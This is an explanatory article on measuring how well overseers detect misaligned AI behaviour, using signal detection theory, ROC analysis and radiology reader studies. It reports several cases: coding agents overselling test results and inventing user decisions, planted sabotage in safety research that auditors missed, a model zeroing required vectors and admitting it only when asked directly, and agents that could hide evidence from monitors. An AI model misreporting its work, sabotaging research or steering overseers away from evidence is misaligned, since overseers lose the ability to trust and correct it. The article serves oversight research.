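# Measuring how accurately overseers detect misaligned AI behavior

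## What an overseer's accuracy means and why radiology offers a method

An overseer is a person or an AI model that reviews an AI system's outputs and actions and judges whether they are misaligned, meaning deceptive, unsafe or otherwise at odds with what the system's developers and users intend. Companies use these judgments to decide whether to release a model and whether to accept a piece of its work. Overseers make mistakes, and researchers can measure how often they miss misaligned behavior and how often they flag acceptable behavior. Radiologists have long had to measure the same kinds of error in their own work and have developed methods for doing so.

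A developer asks a coding agent, an AI system that edits and runs software with little supervision, to repair some code, and the agent later reports that all the tests pass. A reviewer must decide whether the report is honest, using the transcript, a log of the agent's messages, commands and command outputs. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* used an AI model to judge 8,600 real sessions with a written procedure that a human reviewer could follow just as well. The reviewer collects the agent's claims about what it did or checked and looks in the transcript for evidence of each one. A claim that the tests pass is unsupported if the transcript contains no test run, and contradicted if the output shows a failure. The reviewer then asks whether a truthful report was easy to give, whether the agent admitted the specific gap between its claim and the evidence, and whether the report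 would mislead a reasonable user.

Some sessions are easy to judge. One agent reported 256 passing tests and 8 deselected ones, and the output showed the same numbers. Another asked its user sixteen questions through a broken tool, got sixteen empty replies, and wrote up a dozen product decisions that the user had never made. Others are harder. A third agent listed a navigation link under "Verified working" although it could not open the page where the link should appear. It had some basis for the claim, because it had written the link's code and the deployment had succeeded. According to the rubric, repeated judgments of this case would not all agree.

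The researchers found severe overselling, their term for the worst of these misleading reports, in 1.8% of sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection of transcripts. An AI judge produced that figure, so the judge's errors affect it. The team compared the judge with a small hand-labeled set, but mostly checked cases the judge had flagged as severe. Those checks catch false positives but do little to reveal severe cases the judge missed.

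### The four outcomes and the trouble with percent correct

Each transcript here is a case. Scoring a verdict on it takes a reference standard, an independent answer to whether the agent's report really is misleading. A verdict and a reference standard with two values each give four possible outcomes. Suppose a reviewer reads 1,000 transcripts, 20 of which contain a misleading report:

| | Report is misleading (20) | Report is honest (980) |
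|---|---|---|
| Reviewer flags it | 14 hits | 98 false alarms |
| Reviewer approves it | 6 misses | 882 correct rejections |

The hit rate, which medical papers call sensitivity, is the share of misaligned cases that the overseer flags, here 14 of 20, or 70%. The false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable cases that the overseer flags, here 98 of 980, or 10%. Specificity is the share of acceptable cases that the overseer does not flag, here 90%. Prevalence, or the base rate, is the share of all cases that are misaligned, here 2%.

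This reviewer gets 896 of 1,000 verdicts right, or 89.6%. A reviewer who approved every transcript without reading it would get 980 right, or 98%, but would miss all 20 transcripts that contain misaligned behavior.

If *p* is the prevalence, *H* the hit rate and *F* the false-alarm rate, the share of correct verdicts is *pH* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *F*). For someone who approves everything, it is 1 − *p*. A working reviewer scores higher only if *pH* is larger than (1 − *p*)*F*, meaning they have more hits than false alarms. At 2% prevalence and a 70% hit rate, that requires a false-alarm rate below about 1.4%. Very few overseers of difficult material could meet that, and many who fail it would still be worth having. The reviewer in the table finds 14 misleading reports and causes 98 unnecessary second looks, which is worthwhile if a missed case means broken code in production and a second look takes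 five minutes. Percent correct counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, but people who use overseers seldom believe they are.

Percent correct also depends on the mix of cases. On a test set where half the reports are misleading, the same reviewer with the same two rates would score 80%, and the colleague who approves everything would drop to 50%. The better overseer now scores higher, though neither has changed. The main reason to report hit rate and false-alarm rate is that they do not automatically change with the mix. They can still shift if people judge differently when misbehavior is rare, and there is good evidence that people do.

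Neither the hit rate nor the false-alarm rate is enough alone, since an overseer who flags everything has a perfect hit rate. Reporting both still doesn't separate an overseer's ability to recognize misaligned behavior from their readiness to flag it, because an overseer who just becomes more suspicious raises both rates. Signal detection theory is the standard tool for separating ability from readiness. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes it as a theory of judgments from noisy, imperfect evidence, such as whether a medical test result indicates disease or a defendant is guilty. The theory provides one measure of how well a person can distinguish the two states of the world and another, called the criterion, of how much evidence the person wants before responding.

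In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2025) proposed studying human oversight of AI in these terms. They assume that oversight reduces risk only if overseers reliably detect errors, by which they mean both inaccurate and unfair outputs. An overseer can fail because of poor sensitivity or because of response bias, a tendency to report errors too readily or too reluctantly. Sensitivity here means the ability to tell good outputs from bad, which psychologists write *d′*, and not the hit rate that doctors call sensitivity. Better tools or training might help a reviewer who cannot tell an honest report from a misleading one, whereas a reviewer who can, but lets doubtful cases pass, may need different instructions. Langer and colleagues also show that the framework extends to unfairness only after someone has chosen a standard of fairness, because verdicts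 cannot be scored without one. Deception and other kinds of misalignment need a standard for the same reason.

The proposal is conceptual, and others have begun to build on it. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies signal detection to AI overseers. It argues that a judge's accuracy can change because the judge perceives differences better or because the judge has become more suspicious, and that a single score cannot show which. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) also treats monitoring as signal detection, and says that success requires the relevant information to be available and the overseer to notice it and interpret it correctly. For example, if the transcript omits the test output, even a very careful reviewer may miss a false report. A measured hit rate therefore depends on the materials and time the overseer had, as well as on the overseer.

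### What European law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act legally requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those for hiring, credit scoring and medicine. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, spot anomalies and unexpected performance, interpret its output, and override or stop it. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. For remote biometric identification, the article requires, with some exceptions, that two competent people separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law sets no minimum hit rate or maximum false-alarm rate for overseers, and it includes no test that would measure either.

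The duties have not taken effect yet. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that a recent amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed them from August 2026 to December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and to August 2028 for systems under Annex I.

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, contrast two ways an auditor might check compliance. With a checklist, the auditor would check whether the overseer has had training and whether a stop button exists. In an empirical test, overseers would monitor a system for a set period, and the auditor would record whether they detect its faulty outputs and correctly override them. A checklist is cheap, but an auditor using one can certify oversight that does not work. The test measures whether oversight works, but it takes expertise and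 money, its results may not carry over to another setting, and nobody has settled how often to repeat it. Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest combining the two, and warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could pass as compliant.

Evidence from medicine suggests that the checklist alone would be a poor guarantee. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), cites an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly at every level of experience. The radiologists were trained and had full authority to disagree, which is roughly what Article 14 calls for.

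### The radiology reader study

In a reader study, investigators give a set of images to radiologists, called "readers", who interpret them independently, and then score the interpretations against a reference standard. Radiology needed such studies for reasons that also apply to AI oversight. In screening, most images show no disease, so a reader can be right nearly all the time and still miss many of the cancers. Whether a patient had cancer often becomes clear months later, through a biopsy or a tumor that has grown, and by then it is hard to reconstruct how accurate the original reader was overall.

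Readers also differ, a great deal in some cases. *Statistical evaluation of reader variability in assessing the diagnostic performance* concerns five readers who judged the same images of breast tissue, taken during surgery to show whether tumor remained at the edge of the cut. Their sensitivity and specificity varied greatly and tracked their experience with that kind of image. A study with only one of the five would have given a misleading account of the technique, and which misleading account would have depended on who happened to volunteer. (Pooling the five readers' scores beat even the most experienced of them, a result the researchers themselves call preliminary.)

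Radiology usually measures readers' accuracy with a multi-reader multi-case (MRMC) study, in which several readers judge many cases and the analysis allows for chance in the choice of both. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* says the US Food and Drug Administration requires this design before an imaging product goes on sale, while *G4 & the balanced metric family* describes it as frequently recommended. Readers should resemble the doctors who will do the job, and images should come from the patients they will see. Readers should not know which patients are ill or how common illness is in the set. Each reader sees the images in a random order. If a reader must interpret the same case twice, for instance with and without a new tool, the two readings are often at least a month apart so that memory does not help. The reference standard often comes from a panel of experts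 who are not readers in the study. In a fully crossed study every reader interprets every case, while a split-plot study divides the cases among groups of readers.

Nearly all of this applies to AI oversight, with transcripts in place of images. Overseers also disagree, so studies of oversight need several of them too. *CoworkerBench* (2026) tests AI agents as coworkers in an organization. Two human reviewers read each of 157 agent runs and reached the same verdict on only 73.9% of the checks that both answered. An AI judge matched a reviewer on 81.8%. These reviewers were checking whether agents had done their tasks properly, and misalignment may be easier or harder to agree on. Still, the figures show why one person's opinion is a weak reference standard, and why agreement with humans is a weak recommendation for an AI judge when humans agree with each other only about three times in four.

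No full MRMC study of people judging misaligned AI behavior is known as of December 2026. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. A human researcher, standing in for a misaligned AI, carried out ten AI safety experiments honestly and then produced twelve sabotaged versions designed to reach a wrong conclusion. Twenty-five auditors made 104 audits of these 22 records, with AI assistance and 90 minutes of active work per case, and stated each time how likely they thought sabotage was. Assignment was random, and each record received three to six audits. The area under the ROC curve is here the chance that sabotage was rated more likely in an audit of a sabotaged record than in an audit of an honest one. It was 0.59, and guessing would give 0.5.

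As in an MRMC analysis, the researchers let both auditors and experiments vary when they calculated the uncertainty, and the 95% interval ran from 0.37 to 0.77. That range covers both performance worse than guessing and performance good enough to be useful. Unlike in radiology practice, no auditor saw all the cases, the auditors knew that about half were sabotaged, and they learned the right answer after each audit. The study is still much closer to a reader study than anything else available. Even this wide interval took about 156 hours of active auditing, while a radiologist can read an image in minutes. Auditing time may turn out to be the hardest practical difference between the two fields to overcome.

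A deeper difference is that a misaligned AI, unlike a tumor, might choose what to do, and when, according to what its overseers are likely to notice. Before seeing any audits, Shenoy's saboteur rated how easy each attack would be to catch. No human or AI auditor identified any part of the two attacks rated hardest, although auditors were generally no less suspicious of those records than usual. Two attacks are a very small sample, but they illustrate why a hit rate measured on one set of cases may not hold against an adversary who selects others, a problem that cancer screening does not have.

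"Misaligned" is also less clearly defined than "cancer". The agent that listed a link as verified without having seen it overstated its knowledge slightly, and careful judges could disagree about whether that counts as misaligned. Intent is hard to judge as well. Shenoy and colleagues asked their auditors to find deliberate sabotage, but honest research contains bugs and bad choices too, and a flaw in the code looks much the same whether or not it was deliberate.

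AI oversight also has no equivalent of a biopsy, which lets a pathologist settle, for most purposes, whether a radiologist was right. Nobody can yet test a transcript in a similar way to establish that an agent meant to deceive. The sabotage study had a firm answer for each case only because a person had planted the sabotage and recorded where it was.

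## Separating the ability to tell cases apart from the readiness to flag them

Signal detection theory separates an overseer's ability to tell cases apart from their readiness to flag them, using only a hit rate and a false-alarm rate. Its formulas rest on assumptions that a study can partly check.

### Two bell curves and a threshold

Suppose a reviewer's suspicion of each transcript can be placed on a single scale. An honest transcript usually raises little suspicion, though a vague summary or a strange command may raise more. A misleading transcript raises more on average, but a careful false report may raise hardly any. The distributions of suspicion for the two kinds of transcript would therefore overlap. The simplest version of the theory assumes that both are bell curves (normal distributions) of equal width, and that the reviewer flags every transcript that raises their suspicion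 above a fixed threshold.

The hit rate is then the share of the misaligned curve above the threshold, and the false-alarm rate is the share of the acceptable curve above it. Lowering the threshold raises both. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, point out that hits can rise while false alarms fall only if the overlap between the curves shrinks.

The two rates are enough to work out where the curves and the threshold lie, even though nobody can observe another person's suspicion directly. The calculation uses a function *z*, where *z*(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the center, that has a proportion *p* of the area to its left. So *z*(0.5) is 0, *z*(0.8) is about 0.84 and *z*(0.2) is about −0.84.

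Put the center of the acceptable curve at 0, the center of the misaligned curve at *d′* and the threshold at *t*, all in standard deviations. With *H* for the hit rate and *F* for the false-alarm rate, *z*(*F*) = −*t* and *z*(*H*) = *d′* − *t*. Subtracting the first from the second removes the threshold:

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

This is discrimination, the distance between the two curves. An overseer who cannot tell the cases apart at all has a *d′* of 0. The criterion, *c*, is the distance from the midpoint between the curves to the threshold, or *t* − *d′*/2, which works out to:

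*c* = −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)] / 2

A positive *c* means reluctance to flag, and a negative *c* means readiness. Some publications omit the minus sign from the formula, which reverses these meanings. In *Signal Detection Theory*, Wixted (2026) gives a person who says yes too readily a *c* of −1 in the text, but the printed formula would give +1. Anyone comparing published values should first recompute one of them from the raw rates to check the sign.

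### Two overseers with nearly the same ability

Suppose two overseers judge the same test set. Overseer A flags 80% of the misaligned cases and 20% of the acceptable ones, and Overseer B flags 60% and 8%.

| | Overseer A | Overseer B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 80% | 60% |
| False-alarm rate | 20% | 8% |
| *d′* | 0.84 − (−0.84) = 1.68 | 0.25 − (−1.41) = 1.66 |
| *c* | 0 | 0.58 |
| Correct verdicts if half the cases are misaligned | 80% | 76% |
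| Correct verdicts if 2% are misaligned | 80% | 91% |

A has the higher percent correct on one mix of cases and B on the other, but their *d′* values differ by only 0.02, so they discriminate almost equally well. That difference is too small to matter, since with 50 cases of each kind, the standard error of A's *d′* would be nearly 0.3. B needs more evidence than A before flagging a case. If B lowered its threshold until it flagged 20% of acceptable cases, its hit rate would rise to about 79%, almost the same as A's.

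If B can already tell cases apart as well as A, an instruction to flag doubtful cases would raise B's hit rate to A's in an afternoon, though it would also produce more false alarms. A manager who saw only the hit rates might send B for training instead. Training is the right remedy when both overseers are too weak for the job, because it can improve both rates at once, which no instruction about caution could do. For example, if training raised A's *d′* from 1.68 to 2.5 and left *c* at 0, hits would rise from 80% to 89% and false alarms would drop from 20% to 11%.

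Researchers have found differences in threshold in many kinds of work. Stanislaw and Todorov describe factory inspectors who find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. This is usually because their threshold changes, a finding that has led to remedies that would fail if the inspectors were losing their ability to see faults. In jury research, the way a judge defined reasonable doubt changed jurors' willingness to convict, but not how well they told guilty defendants from innocent ones. In the 1940s, radiologists were disturbed to learn that colleagues classified the same X-ray differently, and different thresholds turned out to be part of the reason. Their teachers then had them read every image with a low threshold and reread the suspicious ones with a high one.

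Researchers can shift a language model's threshold directly. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, asked 44 open models whether using a given tool was wise in a given situation, such as running a humidifier in a very dry room or a dangerously wet one. The models were deciding about an action, not overseeing anyone, but the measurement problem is the same. On an outside benchmark, two models had almost identical balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64, although one rarely called a tool and the other called one on most examples. The researchers then shifted models toward acting by adding a vector to their internal activations, and trained four models to imitate their own shifted versions. In those four, the threshold moved without a significant change in sensitivity. Training on correct answers raised sensitivity and also moved the threshold. A developer who trains an AI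 overseer to discriminate better should therefore expect its threshold to shift too, and should measure it again.

Dong and colleagues also found that a criterion can reflect a preference for a particular word rather than caution. Four of the 16 models they tested with reversed questions, such as whether using the tool would be a mistake, preferred the word "No". After the researchers subtracted that preference, the four models' thresholds were close to neutral. An AI overseer that seems reluctant to flag might have the same preference, and asking half the questions the other way round would reveal it.

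### When an overseer makes no errors of one kind

The formulas give no finite value if an overseer catches every misaligned case or raises no false alarms, since *z*(1) and *z*(0) are infinite. Small test sets often produce such scores. An overseer who catches 10 out of 10 misaligned cases would probably still miss one eventually.

The usual fix is the log-linear correction, which adds 0.5 to the numbers of hits and false alarms and 1 to the number of cases of each kind. Suppose the overseer with 10 hits out of 10 also flags 4 of 40 acceptable cases. The corrected hit rate is 10.5/11, or 95.5%, the corrected false-alarm rate is 4.5/41, or 11%, and *d′* is about 2.9. An older rule changes only the extreme rates, replacing 1 with 1 − 1/(2*N*) and 0 with 1/(2*N*), where *N* is the number of cases behind the rate.

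Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects*, compared the two corrections in simulations where the true *d′* was known. The log-linear correction was generally less biased, and its average estimate was always below the true value, while the older rule could err in either direction. Neither was reliable when thresholds were extreme. For example, with a true *d′* of 1, a false-alarm rate of 95% and 100 trials, the older rule gave an average estimate of 0.56. Hautus recommends collecting graded ratings where possible, because corrections are then needed less often.

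No correction can recover information that the test did not collect. If the overseer in the example had caught 100 out of 100 misaligned cases and flagged 40 of 400 acceptable ones, the raw rates would be the same, but *d′* would be about 3.9. The extra point comes entirely from the larger number of cases. When hit rates are near 100%, a reported *d′* depends partly on the size of the test, and a harder set of cases would better measure the overseer's ability.

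Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, apply *d′*, *c* and the log-linear correction to people who check AI-assisted work for unsupported statements. Each of their checking tasks contains only a few errors, so they advise estimating *d′* over several tasks. They also warn that a test that scores only hits rewards suspicion, so they include true but surprising statements alongside the errors to penalize indiscriminate doubt.

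### AI overseers that became more suspicious

*Beyond Accuracy* is the fullest application of these measures to AI overseers so far. Chen and colleagues studied what happens when an overseer sees an account of how the work was done along with the work itself. The account might lead the overseer to trust a bad answer, but it might also give the overseer more claims to doubt.

The study used 19 tasks built from real restaurant reviews. In one, a user wants a French restaurant in Nashville that is cheap and has good food and good service, and an assistant recommends either a restaurant that meets all three requirements or one that is too expensive. The overseer sees the candidates, a set of review excerpts and the recommendation, and must accept or reject it. A wrong recommendation always violates exactly one requirement, and an excerpt that reveals the violation is always shown.

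The researchers varied the assistant's account of its work, which they call a trace, over four levels. The first level had no trace, and the second had a four-step summary. The third listed each requirement as checked. The fourth added a claim that the assistant had re-examined one particular requirement, and this claim was false whenever the recommendation was wrong. The researchers also varied whether each excerpt named the restaurant it described. Five models (two versions of Claude Opus and one model each from MiniMax, Google and Alibaba) judged every combination three times, producing 4,560 judgments, of which 4,551 were usable.

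A hit here is the rejection of a wrong recommendation. Without restaurant names on the excerpts, the five models together scored as follows:

| Trace | Correct verdicts | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 99% | 39% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Summary | 75% | 99% | 50% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Detailed | 70% | 100% | 60% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| Detailed, with false check | 70% | 100% | 60% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

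The overseers rejected nearly every wrong recommendation at every level of trace detail, and in 98% of those rejections they named the requirement that the restaurant actually violated. But they also rejected more correct recommendations as the traces became more detailed. Each step up in detail multiplied the odds of a wrongful rejection by 1.44. Accuracy fell by ten points, which would normally look like a loss of ability, but *d′* stayed roughly level and the criterion moved toward rejection.

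The increase in false alarms varied widely by model. With the most elaborate trace, the Alibaba model's false-alarm rate was 96%, up from 58% with no trace. MiniMax's rose from 53% to 75% and Google's from 37% to 58%. The two Claude models' rates went from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%, changes too small to distinguish from chance.

In about 60% of the wrongful rejections without restaurant names, the model's stated reason was that it could not tell which restaurant a review was about. Adding the names eliminated this reason and lowered the false-alarm rates of the three susceptible models by 21 to 32 percentage points at the most elaborate trace. The rates still rose as the trace became more detailed. In many of the remaining cases, the model rejected a sound recommendation because no review confirmed one of the requirements.

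The claim that ability stayed level is somewhat uncertain, because the hit rates are so close to 100% that *d′* depends heavily on the log-linear correction. Without a trace, the overseers missed 1.4% of the wrong recommendations, about four out of 285 judgments. With a detailed trace, they missed none. If they had still missed four, the false-alarm rate of 60% would have given a *d′* of about 1.9, which would have suggested that detailed traces impair discrimination. If only the threshold had changed, about one miss would be expected, so the observed zero is reasonably consistent with the researchers' account. But that account depends on a small number of judgments, and the three runs of each task were near repeats. The evidence for the rise in false alarms is much stronger.

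The study also did not test the more worrying possibility, that a trace could keep the overseer from noticing evidence that is not in plain view. The disproving review was always in view, so the study found only that a confident trace does not make these models disregard evidence in front of them. A misaligned agent would have reason to hide the evidence, or to write a trace that steers the overseer away from it. The researchers suggest testing buried errors next.

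Whether the shift is harmful depends on how much harm each kind of error does. On an evenly mixed set, showing a detailed trace instead of none avoids 1.4 misses per 100 wrong recommendations but adds 21 false alarms per 100 correct ones. The researchers calculate that this is worthwhile only if a miss does about fifteen times as much harm as a false alarm. Missing a bad restaurant tip does not do that much harm, but missing sabotaged safety research might well.

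### From suspicion ratings to an ROC curve

Yes/no verdicts show how an overseer performs at one threshold. To learn how the same overseer would perform at others, investigators ask for a rating of each case, such as a number from 0 to 100 for how likely the case is to be misaligned. They can then use any rating as the threshold.

Suppose an overseer rates four misaligned cases at 95, 70, 60 and 30, and six acceptable cases at 75, 60, 40, 20, 10 and 5. If only ratings of 95 or more count as flags, the overseer has one hit in four and no false alarms. Lowering the cutoff to 75 adds a false alarm, and lowering it to 70 adds a second hit. Continuing down the scale gives these pairs of rates:

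| Flag ratings of at least | Hits | Hit rate | False alarms | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 1 of 4 | 25% | 0 of 6 | 0% |
| 75 | 1 of 4 | 25% | 1 of 6 | 17% |
| 70 | 2 of 4 | 50% | 1 of 6 | 17% |
| 60 | 3 of 4 | 75% | 2 of 6 | 33% |
| 40 | 3 of 4 | 75% | 3 of 6 | 50% |
| 30 | 4 of 4 | 100% | 3 of 6 | 50% |
| 20 | 4 of 4 | 100% | 4 of 6 | 67% |
| 10 | 4 of 4 | 100% | 5 of 6 | 83% |
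| 5 | 4 of 4 | 100% | 6 of 6 | 100% |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate on the vertical axis against the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis, with the points joined from the lower left corner to the upper right. An overseer who rated cases at random would, on average, follow the diagonal between those corners. A better overseer's curve bends further toward the upper left corner, which represents flagging every misaligned case and no acceptable ones.

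The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes the curve in one number. An easy way to calculate it without drawing anything is to pair each misaligned case with each acceptable one and count how often the misaligned case has the higher rating, with half a point for a tie. The misaligned case rated 95 beats all six acceptable cases. The case rated 70 beats five, the case rated 60 beats four and ties with one, and the case rated 30 beats three. That makes 18.5 points out of 24 pairs, so the AUC is 0.77. Measuring the area under the plotted points gives the same answer.

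Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained this equivalence to radiologists using one reader's ratings of CT images from 109 patients with neurological problems. The reader used a five-point scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal". The 51 abnormal and 58 normal images form 2,958 pairs, and the reader scored 2,642 points, for an AUC of 0.893. A smooth curve fitted to the same ratings gave 0.911. The count is slightly lower because five categories produce many ties, and straight lines between a few points on the curve miss some of the area under it.

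Under the assumption of equal bell curves, AUC and *d′* contain the same information. The difference between the suspicion that a random misaligned case arouses and that of a random acceptable one is itself normally distributed, with mean *d′* and standard deviation √2. The chance that this difference is positive is therefore:

AUC = Φ(*d′*/√2)

Here Φ is the inverse of *z* and turns a position on the bell curve back into a proportion. Overseers A and B both have an AUC of about 0.88. The same formula, solved for *d′*, converts the AUC of 0.59 in the sabotage study by Shenoy and colleagues to a *d′* of about 0.32, so the two curves lay almost on top of each other.

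### How the overall area can mislead

Assuming that the two curves have equal widths is convenient, but Stanislaw and Todorov call this assumption particularly suspect. Misaligned behavior ranges from blatant to nearly invisible, so suspicion may well vary more among misaligned cases than among acceptable ones. Ratings can reveal this difference, which yes/no verdicts at a single threshold cannot. If we apply the *z* function to the hit and false-alarm rates at each rating cutoff and plot the hit rates against the false-alarm rates, the points should fall roughly on a straight line. Its slope *s* is the width of the acceptable curve divided by the width of the misaligned one, so a slope below 1 means that the misaligned cases vary more.

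Suppose Overseer D's misaligned curve is twice as wide as its acceptable curve and centered 2.4 acceptable-curve standard deviations higher. In the two-curve ("binormal") model, the hit rate at any false-alarm rate *F* is Φ(*a* + *b* · *z*(*F*)) (*Comparison of Semiparametric, Parametric, and Nonparametric ROC Analysis for Continuous Diagnostic Tests*). For Overseer D, *a*, the distance between the centers divided by the width of the misaligned curve, is 1.2, and *b*, the same ratio of widths as *s*, is 0.5.

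| False-alarm rate | Overseer B's hit rate | Overseer D's hit rate | *d′* computed for D at this point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25% | 51% | 2.36 |
| 8% | 60% | 69% | 1.90 |
| 20% | 79% | 78% | 1.62 |
| 50% | 95% | 88% | 1.20 |

The last column shows how badly *d′* can behave when its assumptions fail. D's ability is the same in every row, yet the computed value halves as the threshold drops. A researcher who tested D twice, with strict and then with lenient instructions, would wrongly conclude that leniency had damaged D's judgment. A version called *d*ₐ allows for the unequal widths:

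*d*ₐ = √(2/(1 + *s*²)) × [*z*(*H*) − *s* · *z*(*F*)]

It gives 1.52 for D in every row. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) uses *d*ₐ for language models but prints the formula with *s* multiplying *z*(*H*) instead. Under that paper's definition of *s*, this version's value would again change with the threshold.

The curves of B and D cross at a false-alarm rate of about 18%, below which D catches more misaligned cases than B and above which it catches fewer. B has the larger area under the curve (AUC), 0.88 against 0.86, so someone comparing them by AUC would choose B. But a company whose agents produce 10,000 honest sessions a day and whose staff can recheck about a hundred of them has to work at a false-alarm rate near 1%. At that rate D catches twice as many misaligned cases as B. Metz (2006), in *Receiver Operating Characteristic Analysis*, considers this the most dangerous way for AUC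 to mislead, because the curve that is higher in the range people care about can have the smaller total area.

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the mean hit rate over all false-alarm rates from 0 to 100%. In half of that range, the overseer would flag more than half of all acceptable work. No one would run oversight that way, but performance there counts as much toward the AUC as performance at the false-alarm rates people would use.

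One remedy is the partial AUC, the area under the curve within a chosen range of false-alarm rates. For rates between 0 and 10%, dividing the area by the width of the range gives an average hit rate of about 47% for B and about 62% for D, which ranks D higher, as it should for the company. Metz asks investigators to report the range and the exact method of calculation, because the value depends on both. Investigators should choose the range to fit the intended use before they see the curves, because choosing it afterward would let them pick the winner.

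A simpler measure is the hit rate at one fixed false-alarm rate, such as the 25% and 51% in the first row of the table. It is easy to understand and directly relevant if the capacity for rechecking is fixed. Metz objects that doctors can seldom agree on a single false-alarm rate at which to compare tests. Metz adds that decision theory does not favor comparing two curves at the same false-alarm rate anyway, because the best threshold for each depends on the curve's slope, the prevalence, and how bad each kind of error is. Measuring the hit rate at a low false-alarm rate also requires many acceptable cases. With only 100, a 1% false-alarm rate means a single case, so one unusual transcript can decide the result.

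### Why a study should collect a rating and a verdict

Ratings contain more information than verdicts, but collecting only ratings and deriving the verdicts later can cause problems, as it did in radiology. Halligan, Altman and Mallett (2015) examined confidence scores from a study of computer-assisted reading of colon CT scans. The scores clustered in two peaks with little between them. Most of the fitted ROC curve ran through regions without any patient data, and the AUC changed with the fitting method. A related paper, *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests*, found that the AUC was likely to depend on the scores that readers gave to a handful of false positives. Some fitting methods failed for readers who had no false positives.

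Overseers who read transcripts could easily behave like this. A reviewer who finds no test run behind a claim that the tests pass will be close to certain, and one who finds nothing wrong may enter 5 every time without much thought. AI overseers can have this problem too. The Alibaba model in *Beyond Accuracy* reported an average confidence of 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one, so requiring more confidence before acting on its rejections would have helped little. Google's model reported confidence about 16 points lower when it was wrong, so a stricter threshold might help a developer screen out some of its errors.

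A rating alone doesn't show whether the overseer would flag the case. One reviewer who writes 40 may mean "flag this to be safe", while another means "probably fine". Finding the threshold the overseer uses, and hence *c*, requires a verdict. But verdicts without ratings give only a single point on the ROC curve, which isn't enough to tell whether the distributions for benign and misaligned cases are equally wide, or how the overseer would perform under a stricter instruction.

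Comparing an overseer's verdicts with their ratings also provides a check on both, because the verdicts should give a point on or near the curve from the ratings. Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008) tested this in *Binary and multi-category ratings* with radiologists who read the same kind of material under both formats. On average, the radiologists' yes/no results lay close to their own rating curves (mean distance 0.016, 95% interval −0.02 to 0.06). Individual readers can deviate in opposite directions and still average near zero, so it is worth comparing verdicts with ratings for each overseer. If someone's verdicts fall well below the curve, the most likely explanations are that they apply their threshold inconsistently or treat the rating as a separate question, and a short conversation may show which.

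## Building test cases whose true answer is known

Radiologists can build test sets from patients whose later results are known. The Australian test set in *Personal and Network Dynamics in Performance of Knowledge Workers* has 60 mammogram cases, 20 with a biopsy-confirmed cancer and 40 from women whose next screening, two years later, was clear. AI researchers have no equivalent of a biopsy, so they get misaligned cases by writing or altering outputs themselves, inducing a model to misbehave, or searching for misbehavior in ordinary use.

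### Written, induced and natural cases

A researcher who plants a flaw knows what it is and where. Radiologists plant flaws in phantoms, which are artificial body parts for scanning. *Low-contrast lesion detection in neck CT* used the position, size and shape of the inserted lesions as the reference standard.

AI researchers can produce test cases with known answers in bulk. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) used 500 transcripts from STRIDE, a pipeline by Storf and colleagues. One language model writes a transcript in which an agent pursues a misaligned objective, another checks whether it looks realistic, and the pipeline refines it until it passes. The pipeline also records where the misalignment occurs. The transcripts contain realistic details such as tool errors and recoveries, but the misaligned acts are egregious, such as copying out a model's weights or sabotaging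 research. The transcripts also only have to look realistic to a language model, and real agents may behave differently.

Inducing a model to misbehave leaves more of the behavior to the model. In an Anthropic scenario set in an AI lab, Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced the vectors an experiment required with zeros, let the run appear successful, and admitted the change only when asked directly. Evaluators can tell what happened from the altered pipeline without knowing the model's motive.

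Labels that depend on motive are much weaker. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) that researchers lack examples they can confidently call strategic deception, meaning a systematic attempt to cause a false belief to achieve some outcome. In one benchmark scenario, the model plays a secret service agent with a security breach to hide, and the president asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro said they were, but it also described its own ramrod posture and steady voice. The benchmark would count this as dishonest, although the model may just have been writing fiction. In another test, a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model. That identity was so hard to dislodge that the researchers think the prompt changed what the model believed, in which case calling itself Qwen was not a lie. The same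 doubt applies to models trained to misbehave. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may have learned to do so automatically, without aiming to make Alice believe anything.

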